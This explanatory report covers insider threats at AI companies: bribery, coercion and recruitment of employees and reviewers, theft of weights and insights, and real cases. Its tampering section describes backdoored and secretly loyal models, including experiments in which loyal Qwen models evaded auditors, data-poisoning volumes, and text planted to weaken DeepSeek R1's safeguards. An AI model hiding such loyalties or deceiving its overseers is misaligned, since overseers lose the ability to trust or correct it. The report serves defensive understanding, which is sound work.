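# Recruitment, bribery and coercion of insiders and reviewers at AI companies

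## What is an insider threat at an AI company, and who are the reviewers?

An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use it, knowingly or not, to harm the organisation or others. Banks and armies face this threat too, but at a company that develops advanced AI, the access extends to the models, the methods for building them, and the checks a new model must pass before anyone outside can use it. People still make the final decision in many of those checks, such as an engineer who approves a change to the code or a committee that signs off a release. An attacker who wants to copy a model, alter it or rush its release can try to break into the company's computers, or try to bribe, persuade or frighten an employee or reviewer into helping.

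CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, whatever their intentions. This includes contractors, vendors, repair workers with a badge and people who have left. Until May 2023, NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, counted only people who exploited their legitimate access or intended to. Under its new definition, which does not require malice, nearly every insider at an AI company is an honest employee. NPSA made the change partly because its research showed that people also cause harm without meaning to, and partly because the old wording did not distinguish everyone with access from the few who become a threat.

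### Five kinds of insider

There is no standard list of insider threat types. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from an American intelligence and security association, describes how organisations each invent their own, using related but dissimilar terms. For AI companies, it helps to separate five types because they differ in their causes and in what would stop them.

Careless insiders don't intend any harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, such as letting a stranger follow them through a secure door despite knowing the rules, from accidents, such as sending a confidential document to a competitor by mistyping an address. A self-motivated insider intends to cause harm, or at least to profit, and acts only on their own behalf. CISA mentions people who want to get even over a missed promotion or bonus, and people who steal data in the mistaken hope of advancing their careers.

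A recruited insider acts for an outside party in return for money or favours, or out of belief. CISA calls this "collusive" and notes in its guidance that cybercriminals frequently do the recruiting. A coerced insider also acts for an outside party, but because someone has threatened them, their family, their legal status or their reputation. The term "recruited insider" usually covers both. The difference has little effect on the company's losses but matters a good deal for prevention, because a person under threat may badly want a way out, which a paid insider may not.

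The planted insider was working for someone else before the company hired them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists deceptive remote hiring and insider recruitment as ways states are seeking access to American AI technology. CISA's page has no separate heading for coerced or planted insiders, though its guidance has been moving toward covering them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's 2026 revision adds material on remote work and on AI used to manipulate or deceive. Some researchers now also count AI systems as insiders, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) does, but the five kinds above are all people.

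### What an insider can copy, carry out or change

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, that a thief can use stolen weights at once, with no further research. The developer cannot get the copy back. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the thief can then retrain the model to remove its safety measures.

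Insiders can also reach models that the public cannot. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of models, without the usual safety filters, for testing. Delaney and colleagues therefore count misuse as a separate danger. An employee could use such a model for a cyberattack or weapons work without copying anything.

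Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They are very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some are whole training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. An insight's value has little to do with how hard it is to protect, and the experts RAND consulted said that even some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

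Whether stolen insights are worth more than stolen weights depends on who receives them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model they trained from then on. But the method would not have given them a working model, so they would still have needed the computers, data and engineers to train one. A rival laboratory or a large state has those resources. Most criminal gangs do not, though they could sell the insight to someone who does.

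Tampering, the third harm, is the hardest to picture because nothing is taken from the company. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides it into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more wasteful of computing power, and ordinary performance tests tend to detect it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker without changing its abilities.

The crudest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which testers can find by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its maker chose. For example, a coding model might write sound code except in software it recognises as the US government's. Testers will see nothing wrong unless they happen to recreate those conditions. A secret loyalty goes further, giving the model a hidden disposition to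 advance the interests of whoever tampered with it. In its fullest form, the model needs no fixed trigger and decides when to act.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) counts a model's loyalty as secret only if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary, called the principal, may be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. The paper's summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes the best experimental evidence so far. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into freely downloadable Qwen-2.5 models, which then favoured a principal under particular conditions. Auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from unmodified ones. Asking the models directly about the loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

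The summary's example from a deployed product is weaker. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was an unintended result of the model identifying xAI as its maker. The behaviour shows what favouring a principal can look like from outside, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

No one has yet demonstrated a broad loyalty, where a model judges for itself when and how to help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models they were writing about could not yet scheme on someone's behalf, but expected that to change soon. In a follow-up post from May 2026, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that the real danger comes when AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because a disloyal model could then train its loyalty into its successors. That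 point has since come closer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that AI agents led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

### Why late tampering usually needs someone inside

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to shape how it behaves.

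An outsider can reach the earlier stage by publishing material. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot control whether the text gets through the company's filters or has the intended effect.

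Their estimate starts from Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At about 1,150 tokens each, a token being a word or part of one, those documents total roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned data, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a far larger model, which the original experiment did not test. An insider who can add data after the filtering step avoids the thousandfold increase.

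Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check this data less strictly because they expect poisoning to come from the internet rather than from colleagues. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme about hidden triggers in AI, notes more generally that someone with legitimate access doesn't need the elaborate break-in that an outsider does.

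There are exceptions, since some developers train their models on users' thumbs-up ratings, which outsiders can give in bulk, and some post-training data is public. Companies also buy data from outside suppliers. Under CISA's definition, a supplier's employees count as insiders if the developer has given them access, even if they have never visited the developer's offices.

Timing also favours the late stage. In a hypothetical from Banerjee's post, an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, and the remaining three months of honest training might erase it. A loyalty planted at the very end would have no later training to survive, but frontier models now receive updates for as long as they are in use, so their training has no fixed end.

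### Why executives as well as junior engineers

Banerjee and Aarne rank the likely attackers on AI integrity, those who would tamper with models and not just steal them. They put states first because of their resources and their record of attacking targets such as industrial control systems. They rate insiders "moderately likely" attackers, along with terrorist groups, though they give terrorists less chance of success. Ordinary criminals barely figure in the ranking because theft and ransomware pay better than subverting a model. The rankings are the two researchers' judgements and are not based on frequency data. The categories also overlap, since a state's spy employed at an AI company is both a state attacker and an insider.

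Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among insiders. A chief executive or chief technology officer can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the people who would review it. The temptation to abuse this power also grows as the technology advances. Someone in charge of a model far ahead of all others could give it a hidden loyalty to themselves and use it to shape public debate or government policy. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as proof that senior people do abuse unaccountable power. Those were frauds on investors, customers and regulators, which are far removed from subverting an AI model, but they do show how internal checks can fail when the wrongdoing starts at the top.

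Junior researchers and engineers are a risk because they work with the training systems, data and weights every day, and their actions attract far less notice than an executive's. A company that monitored only junior staff or only leaders would miss either the people with this daily access or the people best able to turn the monitoring off.

In a later post, Banerjee is most concerned about company leadership and state actors, and adds that senior roles will be among the last that AI takes over. He still argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than an AI that develops bad goals by accident. An attacker would probably have to direct an AI researcher in plain language, so monitors could concentrate on what people type. The list of plausible principals is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority people, or 500 to 2,000 including all technical insiders. Someone who corrupts one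 company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals' models, so those models can be used to check it.

The argument about monitoring seems the weakest of these, because Banerjee himself says that executives can bypass monitoring. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead, which would leave no equal to check it.

### The reviewers

A reviewer is anyone whose approval or judgement is needed before something proceeds. At an AI developer that covers at least six groups:

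- Code reviewers approve changes to the software that trains, tests and runs models. By November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90% of the code that went into the company's codebase, so much of what arrives for review has no human author.
- Access approvers decide who may use an unreleased model, retrain it, or read and copy its weights.
- Data raters judge which of a model's answers are better. Where training uses their ratings, their preferences become part of the model. Many work for outside firms.
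- Safety evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, and report results that others rely on.
- Release committees and senior officers decide whether a model goes into use. Pistillo and colleagues found that chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers (who oversee a company's safety policy) and safety and security committees still make these decisions.
- Outside auditors check the company's account of its own safeguards, often with some access to the systems concerned.

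People review very little of what happens below the level of those large decisions. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and Pistillo and colleagues report that staff read around 50 of them. They estimate that humans review under 0.01% of all internal AI activity, and warn that reviewers facing so much output may rubber-stamp it. Sparse review makes corrupting a reviewer more valuable because fewer people could catch a bad change before it takes effect. Rubber-stamping would add to that value by making a dishonest approval hard to distinguish from a hasty one.

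One corrupt approval can be as useful to an attacker as a theft. A person can help steal a model's weights without touching them, by giving an accomplice permission to copy them. Approving tampering may help the attacker more. Stolen weights give the thief a single model, which newer ones soon surpass, while an approval that lets poisoned data into post-training alters the model that every customer then uses.

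Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case set in 2028, in which a backdoored coding model goes unnoticed for nine months. During that time, banks, defence contractors and government agencies fill their systems with its code, and afterwards nobody can tell which code is safe. The attackers in the story break in from outside, but they would have achieved the same result more easily with the help of a reviewer who approved the poisoned data.

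An improper approval is also harder to notice, because approving requests is the reviewer's job, while moving a huge file off a guarded server is unusual. A safety evaluator might only have to omit a result. All this assumes that one person's approval is enough. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise any release or any change to training data, so an attacker who has bribed one reviewer would still need to recruit another.

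### Who might be behind an insider

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes the most resources a single operation could draw on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic insights.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
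| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker trying their luck |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, including intelligence officers | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top state's highest-priority operations |

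RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because a company has to invest about as much to defend against either, though RAND acknowledges in a footnote that the defensive measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have the ten-person team or million dollars associated with OC3, but their access makes up for the lack of money and expertise.

The OC3 grade fits an insider who acts alone. When a state directs the insider, OC3 access is combined with OC4 or OC5 resources, and the insider's own limits matter less. The state's specialists can work out what to take and how to get it out, intercept communications and provide legal cover. An agency with a year or more available can wait for its recruit to be promoted. RAND's list of methods includes bribes, extortion and placing candidates in jobs, all of which let a state use money and patience to gain access it did not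 have. The state can also use what it receives, including insights that would be worth little to a lone thief without a data centre. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations at the OC4 level in a year.

A company that has prepared for OC3 has prepared for an insider acting alone, but may still be vulnerable to one backed by an intelligence service. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, the company's security and safety standard for its more dangerous models, because defending against them would require more investment in security than the company had yet made. Banerjee forecasts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated, but gives no evidence that any particular agent is already in place.

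## How do adversaries recruit or coerce employees?

Intelligence services recruit people in stages, most of which look harmless to the person being recruited. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Burkett in the CIA's journal, lists six: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and finally either passing the agent to another officer or ending the relationship. The agent is the recruited person, and the case officer is the professional who recruits them. Burkett was writing for American officers who recruit foreigners, but knowing the sequence can also help an employee of an AI company recognise an approach from anyone with the time to follow it.

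### What the employee sees at each stage

During spotting, the recruiter looks for people whose jobs put them close to what the recruiter wants. At an AI company, that could be a researcher who works on a training method, someone who approves access requests, or a contractor who rates data. The employee usually doesn't notice anything at this stage.

Assessment starts when someone contacts the employee with a plausible reason. They ask what the employee works on, who else is on the team, and whether the company treats people well. Any new acquaintance might ask these things, but it's more unusual for one to keep returning to what the employee can access and whether they're unhappy, while staying vague about their own job.

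Development can take months or years. Burkett describes officers doing small favours, such as helping with a visa, because people feel they should give something back. To the employee, the favours seem out of proportion to the friendship. The officer then asks for something trivial, and Burkett's classic example is the internal telephone directory. The directory is worth little, but the employee has now handed over something that wasn't public, and the next request seems similar.

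A recruiter may explicitly ask an employee to work for the other side. The officers Burkett describes present this as an opportunity that will soon pass, so the employee feels hurried. The request can also be made so gradually that the employee realizes only afterwards that they have agreed.

During handling, the agent receives regular tasks and instructions on how to communicate, and has to keep the relationship secret from colleagues and family. Burkett writes that agents must also keep doing their ordinary jobs well, because those jobs give them access, and that many burn out or make so many mistakes that the officer suspends contact. Eventually, a stranger may take over as the contact, or the messages may stop.

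*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes a case that shows how ordinary the middle stages of recruitment can be. Tai Shen Kuo came from Taiwan to Louisiana in 1972 on a tennis scholarship, and later ran a tennis club, a restaurant and a furniture shop in New Orleans. When he expanded his business to China, a mutual friend introduced him to "a good person to know" at a government-backed friendship association. This contact, who worked for the Chinese government, supported Kuo's business and encouraged him to find out from friends in US government jobs what Washington was planning. One friend, the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen, pleaded guilty in 2008 to passing on secrets that he wrongly believed were going to Taiwan.

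Criminals rarely have years to spend recruiting an employee. They may make their request within weeks, as a man did when he offered a Tesla employee money in 2020.

### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Case officers sum up people's reasons for spying in the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego (or excitement). Money includes whatever it can pay for, such as school fees or a way out of debt. Ideology covers people like Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary. Coercion means blackmail and threats. Ego includes both vanity and resentment, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion.

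Burkett thinks the scheme is no longer useful, mainly because it only identifies a weakness. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, afraid of bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell some information for $50,000, intending to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who received him, paid him and made no threats. He asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing which of its own people might give him away. Ames then wrote down the names of virtually all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union, which his need for money doesn't explain.

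The labels also depend on who applies them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, as someone who did it for money, while other writers use him as the textbook case of ego. Burkett classes Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, as an ideologue, but other accounts describe him as bitter about a promotion. A company that tried to predict betrayal by sorting its staff into the four categories would have had trouble placing either man.

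Burkett's alternative borrows six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (the sense that other people are doing it too). These pressures work on nearly everybody, so adversaries might recruit even an employee without debts or grievances. But the evidence is thinner than Burkett suggests, because Cialdini's experiments tested everyday requests and Burkett connects them to spying through anecdotes.

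Burkett writes that people forced into espionage "rarely make ideal agents" because they are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment, and some turn on the officer handling them. CIA training discourages coercion for that reason. But Burkett has in mind agents who report for years. Coercion could still work against a reviewer at an AI company, who would need to approve only one bad access request.

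### What studies of caught spies found

Herbig's study, written for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Herbig groups them by when they began and identifies each person's only or main motive.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
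|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Money was the most common motive in every period, but in the last, from 1990 on, it was barely ahead of divided loyalties, Herbig's term for putting another country or cause before the United States. Nearly half of the 209 people had a single motive, but mixed motives became more common over time. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 45 had more than one, which supports Burkett's complaint about one-word explanations. Money played some part for 37 of the 67 (55%), divided loyalties for 30 (45%), and ingratiation, the wish to help or please someone, for 22 (33%). Herbig's summary gives a lower figure for money, 28%, because it counts the share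 of all recorded motives rather than the share of people.

In the latest group, 60% of these people volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. The other 40% were recruited, three in five of them by a foreign intelligence service and the rest by family or friends. So a foreign service made the first approach in only about a quarter of recent cases.

Spying also paid poorly. Of the 50 recent offenders whose payment Herbig could establish, 34 received nothing, often because investigators stepped in before they had delivered anything. Only three received $100,000 or more. In a smaller change that bears directly on algorithmic insights, the spy's own memory rose from 5% of the recorded transmission media in the earliest group of cases to 14% in the latest.

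These figures are of limited use to an AI company. They cover only people who got caught, and Herbig's team judged motives from published sources, sometimes only from the offender's own excuses. Most of the cases concern government secrets. The sample is also limited to Americans, so it leaves out foreign engineers on work visas with parents in authoritarian countries, who are probably more exposed to coercion than anyone in it. The zeros in the coercion row are therefore weak evidence that threats no longer matter. Even within the sample, coercion was a lesser motive for two people in each of the later groups.

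### The critical path

MICE describes motives, and the recruitment cycle describes what the recruiter does. The critical-path model, which Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, adds the employer's response. It starts with a person who has some predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric condition or risky associates. The person comes under stress at home, at work or over money, then begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The organisation responds badly, by ignoring the signs or by punishing the person in a way that deepens the grievance. Each step makes a harmful act more likely, but most people who take the early steps never harm anyone.

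Ames fits the model closely. He drank heavily, and in 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. In the 1980s a divorce and debts put him under strain. After he began selling secrets, he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work, on a salary of less than $70,000. The CIA had given him a counterintelligence post with access to its Soviet cases. He was arrested nine years after his visit to the embassy.

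The model is easy to fit to Ames in hindsight, but many loyal employees also have drinking problems, divorces and debts. Its last step is more useful, because an employer can control how it responds to a struggling employee, though not that person's childhood or marriage. The model is less useful for coercion, because a reliable employee whose brother has just been threatened may change suddenly, with no predisposition or long decline beforehand.

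### Seven ways of using people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven methods under "human intelligence" (getting secrets through people). The broadest is "bribes and cooperation", in which an outsider pays or persuades someone with access, asks for something "as a favor", or works with an employee who already wants revenge or serves a cause. Besides Montes and Hanssen, their examples include US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for sending information to China in exchange for bribes.

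Extortion replaces the reward with a threat of physical, legal, financial or other harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the extortionist often manufactures the threat. The extortionist talks someone into a small improper act by presenting it as insignificant, then reveals that it was serious, perhaps a crime, and threatens to report it. The same contact can turn bribery into extortion in this way, because the employee who took the money now has something to hide.

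Adversaries can also threaten employees who have done nothing wrong. Family is the most obvious target, particularly when relatives live under the government that wants the information. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a relative in China has little room to refuse. In a case that a Brooklyn jury decided in 2023, people acting for the Chinese government had flown a man's elderly father to the United States to press the son to return to China. They were not seeking his employer's secrets, but an agency could put the same pressure on an engineer.

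A creditor can use an employee's debt as leverage, and so can a stranger who offers to clear it. Immigration status can also make an employee vulnerable to pressure. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Anyone who can credibly threaten that worker's job, including a manager who wants a reviewer to sign something, can therefore also threaten their ability to stay in the country. These vulnerabilities are not evidence that an employee is disloyal.

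The third method is seduction, in which an adversary starts a romantic or sexual relationship to obtain information, often over a long period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI research is vulnerable to this because the community is small and its members attend the same conferences. The warning sign is a partner's steady interest in work that the employee shouldn't discuss.

In candidate placement, the adversary trains its own people and helps them get hired. This is expensive, but an agency can prepare them long before it chooses a target. Adversaries already use a cheaper version. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and had passed four video interviews. The company noticed when malware began loading on his new laptop.

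Organisational leverage targets the company rather than one employee. An investor or partner builds financial or legal influence that looks innocent, and later uses it to demand access. As an example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets. Employees would see their own management telling them to share more with a partner than the work requires, which is awkward to question.

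Former employees may share what they know out of belief, to advance at a competitor, or under bribery or threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some don't realise that what they know belongs to anyone. Their example is the 2025 indictment of a man who allegedly uploaded a US technology firm's information before leaving to start his own company. This risk therefore begins while the person is still employed.

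Elicitation is the hardest of the seven to notice because the employee never agrees to anything. Someone steers a friendly conversation at a poster session, over dinner or in an online forum so that the researcher volunteers the information they want. AI researchers like to talk about their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. An ordinary colleague will usually accept "I can't talk about that", so a person who rephrases the question and tries again deserves more caution.

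### How feasible these methods are

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights rated five human-intelligence methods for each grade of attacker, from an amateur (OC1) to a top state's priority operation (OC5). Methods with identical scores share a column here.

| Attacker grade | Bribery or extortion | Placing a candidate or using leverage over the company | Access the company itself approves |
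|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| OC4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security. Success means that the method directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if it doesn't deliver them. The scores for bribery and extortion jump most at OC3, the grade that includes crime syndicates, so spy agencies aren't the only threat. Even when each attempt has a low score, the overall risk can be high if many people try. If ten amateurs each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

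The scores are rough. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than averages, and reports that the experts disagreed much more about human intelligence than about ordinary hacking.

For the 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human-intelligence threats and other weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. This seems to contradict the 1s in the table. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, so readers cannot compare the two sets of scores method by method.

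Part of the gap probably comes from what the experts were rating. The newer list includes former employees and elicitation, and an amateur can pick up information at a party without a budget or an intelligence service. The information at risk also differs, since someone can reveal an insight in conversation but not a set of model weights. To explain why the experts put human intelligence at the top of their concerns, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to employees who let things slip in casual conversations, conference talks and social gatherings, where technical controls can't help.

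That is a good reason to worry about people, but more about their carelessness than their corruption. The ranking doesn't show that bribery or blackmail is the most likely way for an AI company to lose its secrets. The panel was also uneven, with three specialists in human-intelligence attacks and one in AI research.

### False consultancies and invented people

Much spotting and assessing now happens on professional networking sites, where a recruiter can pose as a headhunter or consultant without leaving home. In 2020 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in Washington to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had set up a fake consultancy and advertised jobs, and according to court documents he received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He asked some of the people he found to write reports,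 which he said were for clients in Asia. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online.

The consultant who contacts an employee may not be a real person. In 2019 the Associated Press reported on "Katie Jones", a LinkedIn profile that listed a job at a Washington think tank and had connected with well-placed people in American politics. Experts who examined the profile picture concluded that it was probably computer-generated. Nobody established who was behind the profile or whether it had obtained any secrets.

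Creating a fake contact took some skill in 2019 and takes very little now. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at RAND, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that frontier AI is already changing human-intelligence operations, and that researchers have given this far less attention than AI's effect on intelligence analysis. Fluent English, a consistent career history and a face on a video call used to be modest evidence that a contact was real, but they are weaker evidence now. It is safer for an employee to find the firm's number independently and ask whether the person works there, though this won't help if the firm is itself a front.

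### Talent plans and ordinary job offers

Many governments pay to attract scientists, and accepting their money is not espionage. China's Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of these programmes, began in 2008 and offered researchers funding, laboratories and posts in China, sometimes alongside their existing jobs. But the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 lists features that can make a foreign talent programme "malign", including handing over intellectual property without authorisation, hiding membership from an employer or funder, and a contract that the participant can leave only in extraordinary circumstances.

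Lying to a government about involvement in a foreign talent programme can be a crime even without proof that any secrets were passed on. In 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of charges that included lying to federal authorities about his part in China's Thousand Talents Plan, but prosecutors did not charge him with espionage. By contrast, prosecutors linked the former Google engineer Linwei Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme with his alleged theft of AI secrets.

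Employees also need to be able to tell an adversary's approach from an ordinary job offer, which AI researchers often receive. High pay is not a warning sign by itself, since legitimate employers also offer it. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A normal employer puts its name on the offer, pays for future work and wants the person to leave their present job. It may also tell candidates not to bring any documents with them. Someone recruiting an insider generally wants something that belongs to the present employer, wants the arrangement kept secret, and often wants the person to stay in their job.

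Ordinary hiring can be hard to distinguish from soliciting trade secrets when a competitor hires someone largely for what they know. California, home to many AI companies, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people working for a rival, but trade-secret law still applies after they move. A researcher may therefore take their general skill anywhere, but not the details of an unpublished training method. An interviewer who goes from asking "how would you approach this problem?" to "how does your team do it?" has moved from testing general skill to seeking confidential details, whether or not they meant to.

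### An invented example: the expert call

Firms known as expert networks arrange calls between investors and people who understand an industry, and the experts earn an hourly fee. Secrets have leaked this way before. In 2011, New York juries convicted an employee and a consultant of one expert network over inside information that went to traders. The researcher, company and consultancy below are fictional.

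Hanna works on post-training at an AI company and approves some requests for access to unreleased models. A consultancy she hasn't heard of offers her $400 for an hour's call about "trends in model training", on behalf of an investor it won't name. Clients in this business often stay anonymous, but a reputable consultancy would normally ask about her employer's rules and tell her not to reveal anything confidential. The first warning sign is that this one does neither.

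The call starts with a discussion of published papers. After twenty minutes, the caller asks Hanna how large her team is, who signs off on what, and whether she feels the company values her. The shift in questions from the papers to Hanna and her access is the warning sign.

A week later the caller offers $2,000 for a two-page note and suggests that they deal with each other directly instead of through the consultancy. The fee is now higher and the work easier, and cutting out the consultancy would remove the only other party with a record of the arrangement. Hanna hasn't revealed anything secret so far. She could still stop and tell her security team, and she would only have to explain a phone call she should have cleared first.

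She writes the note. The caller likes it and asks for her department's organisation chart, "just for context". The chart seems dull, but its contents matter less than the fact that it is the first non-public material she has sent.

The client next offers her $15,000 to say, by Friday, which of two training approaches worked better in her company's unpublished experiments. She could answer in three sentences, without copying any files. The warning signs are the sudden urgency and a fee that is too high for so short an answer unless the information is worth far more to someone else.

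Hanna says no. The caller, friendly until now, remarks that her employer might disapprove of the earlier payments, and asks whether her visa depends on her job. This is extortion, even though the caller hasn't openly threatened anything. He then says she can forget the experiments if she approves one access request from a contractor whose name he'll send her.

If she reports him now, she will have to admit to $2,400, a two-page note and an organisation chart. Approving the request first would give her more to admit and give the caller a much stronger threat to use next time.

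## What has happened at AI companies so far?

Insider cases at four AI companies (OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and xAI) have become public in enough detail to compare. A jury convicted the Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. The OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Most of what outsiders know about the ByteDance and xAI cases comes from those companies, which made the accusations. In three of the four cases, someone outside the company had offered the insider a job or was trying to. But offering someone a job is very different from asking them to steal, and prosecutors haven't yet proved in court that anyone asked an insider to steal.

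### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 after five years at Meta. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that, according to his online profiles, he was an engineering lead on the company's platform for AI agents. Almost everything known about what he did next comes from prosecutors and OpenAI, and no jury has heard the case yet.

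Prosecutors allege that from 24 September 2026 the employee used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building an audio recorder and encrypting its recordings. He also allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders met. Cameras elsewhere in the San Francisco office filmed him about six times that month near an executive conference room he was not authorized to use. The room itself had no camera, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

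The Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the device was planted on about 28 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television in a room where OpenAI's executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and their dealings with governments.

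On 30 September, a team that OpenAI employs to look for bugs found the device while sweeping the room. The company says it used its own AI models to understand the device and work out which employee had planted it, and that it then went to the FBI. It has given little detail about how the models helped. OpenAI may have identified the employee largely from the footage of someone lingering in a room he had no reason to be in.

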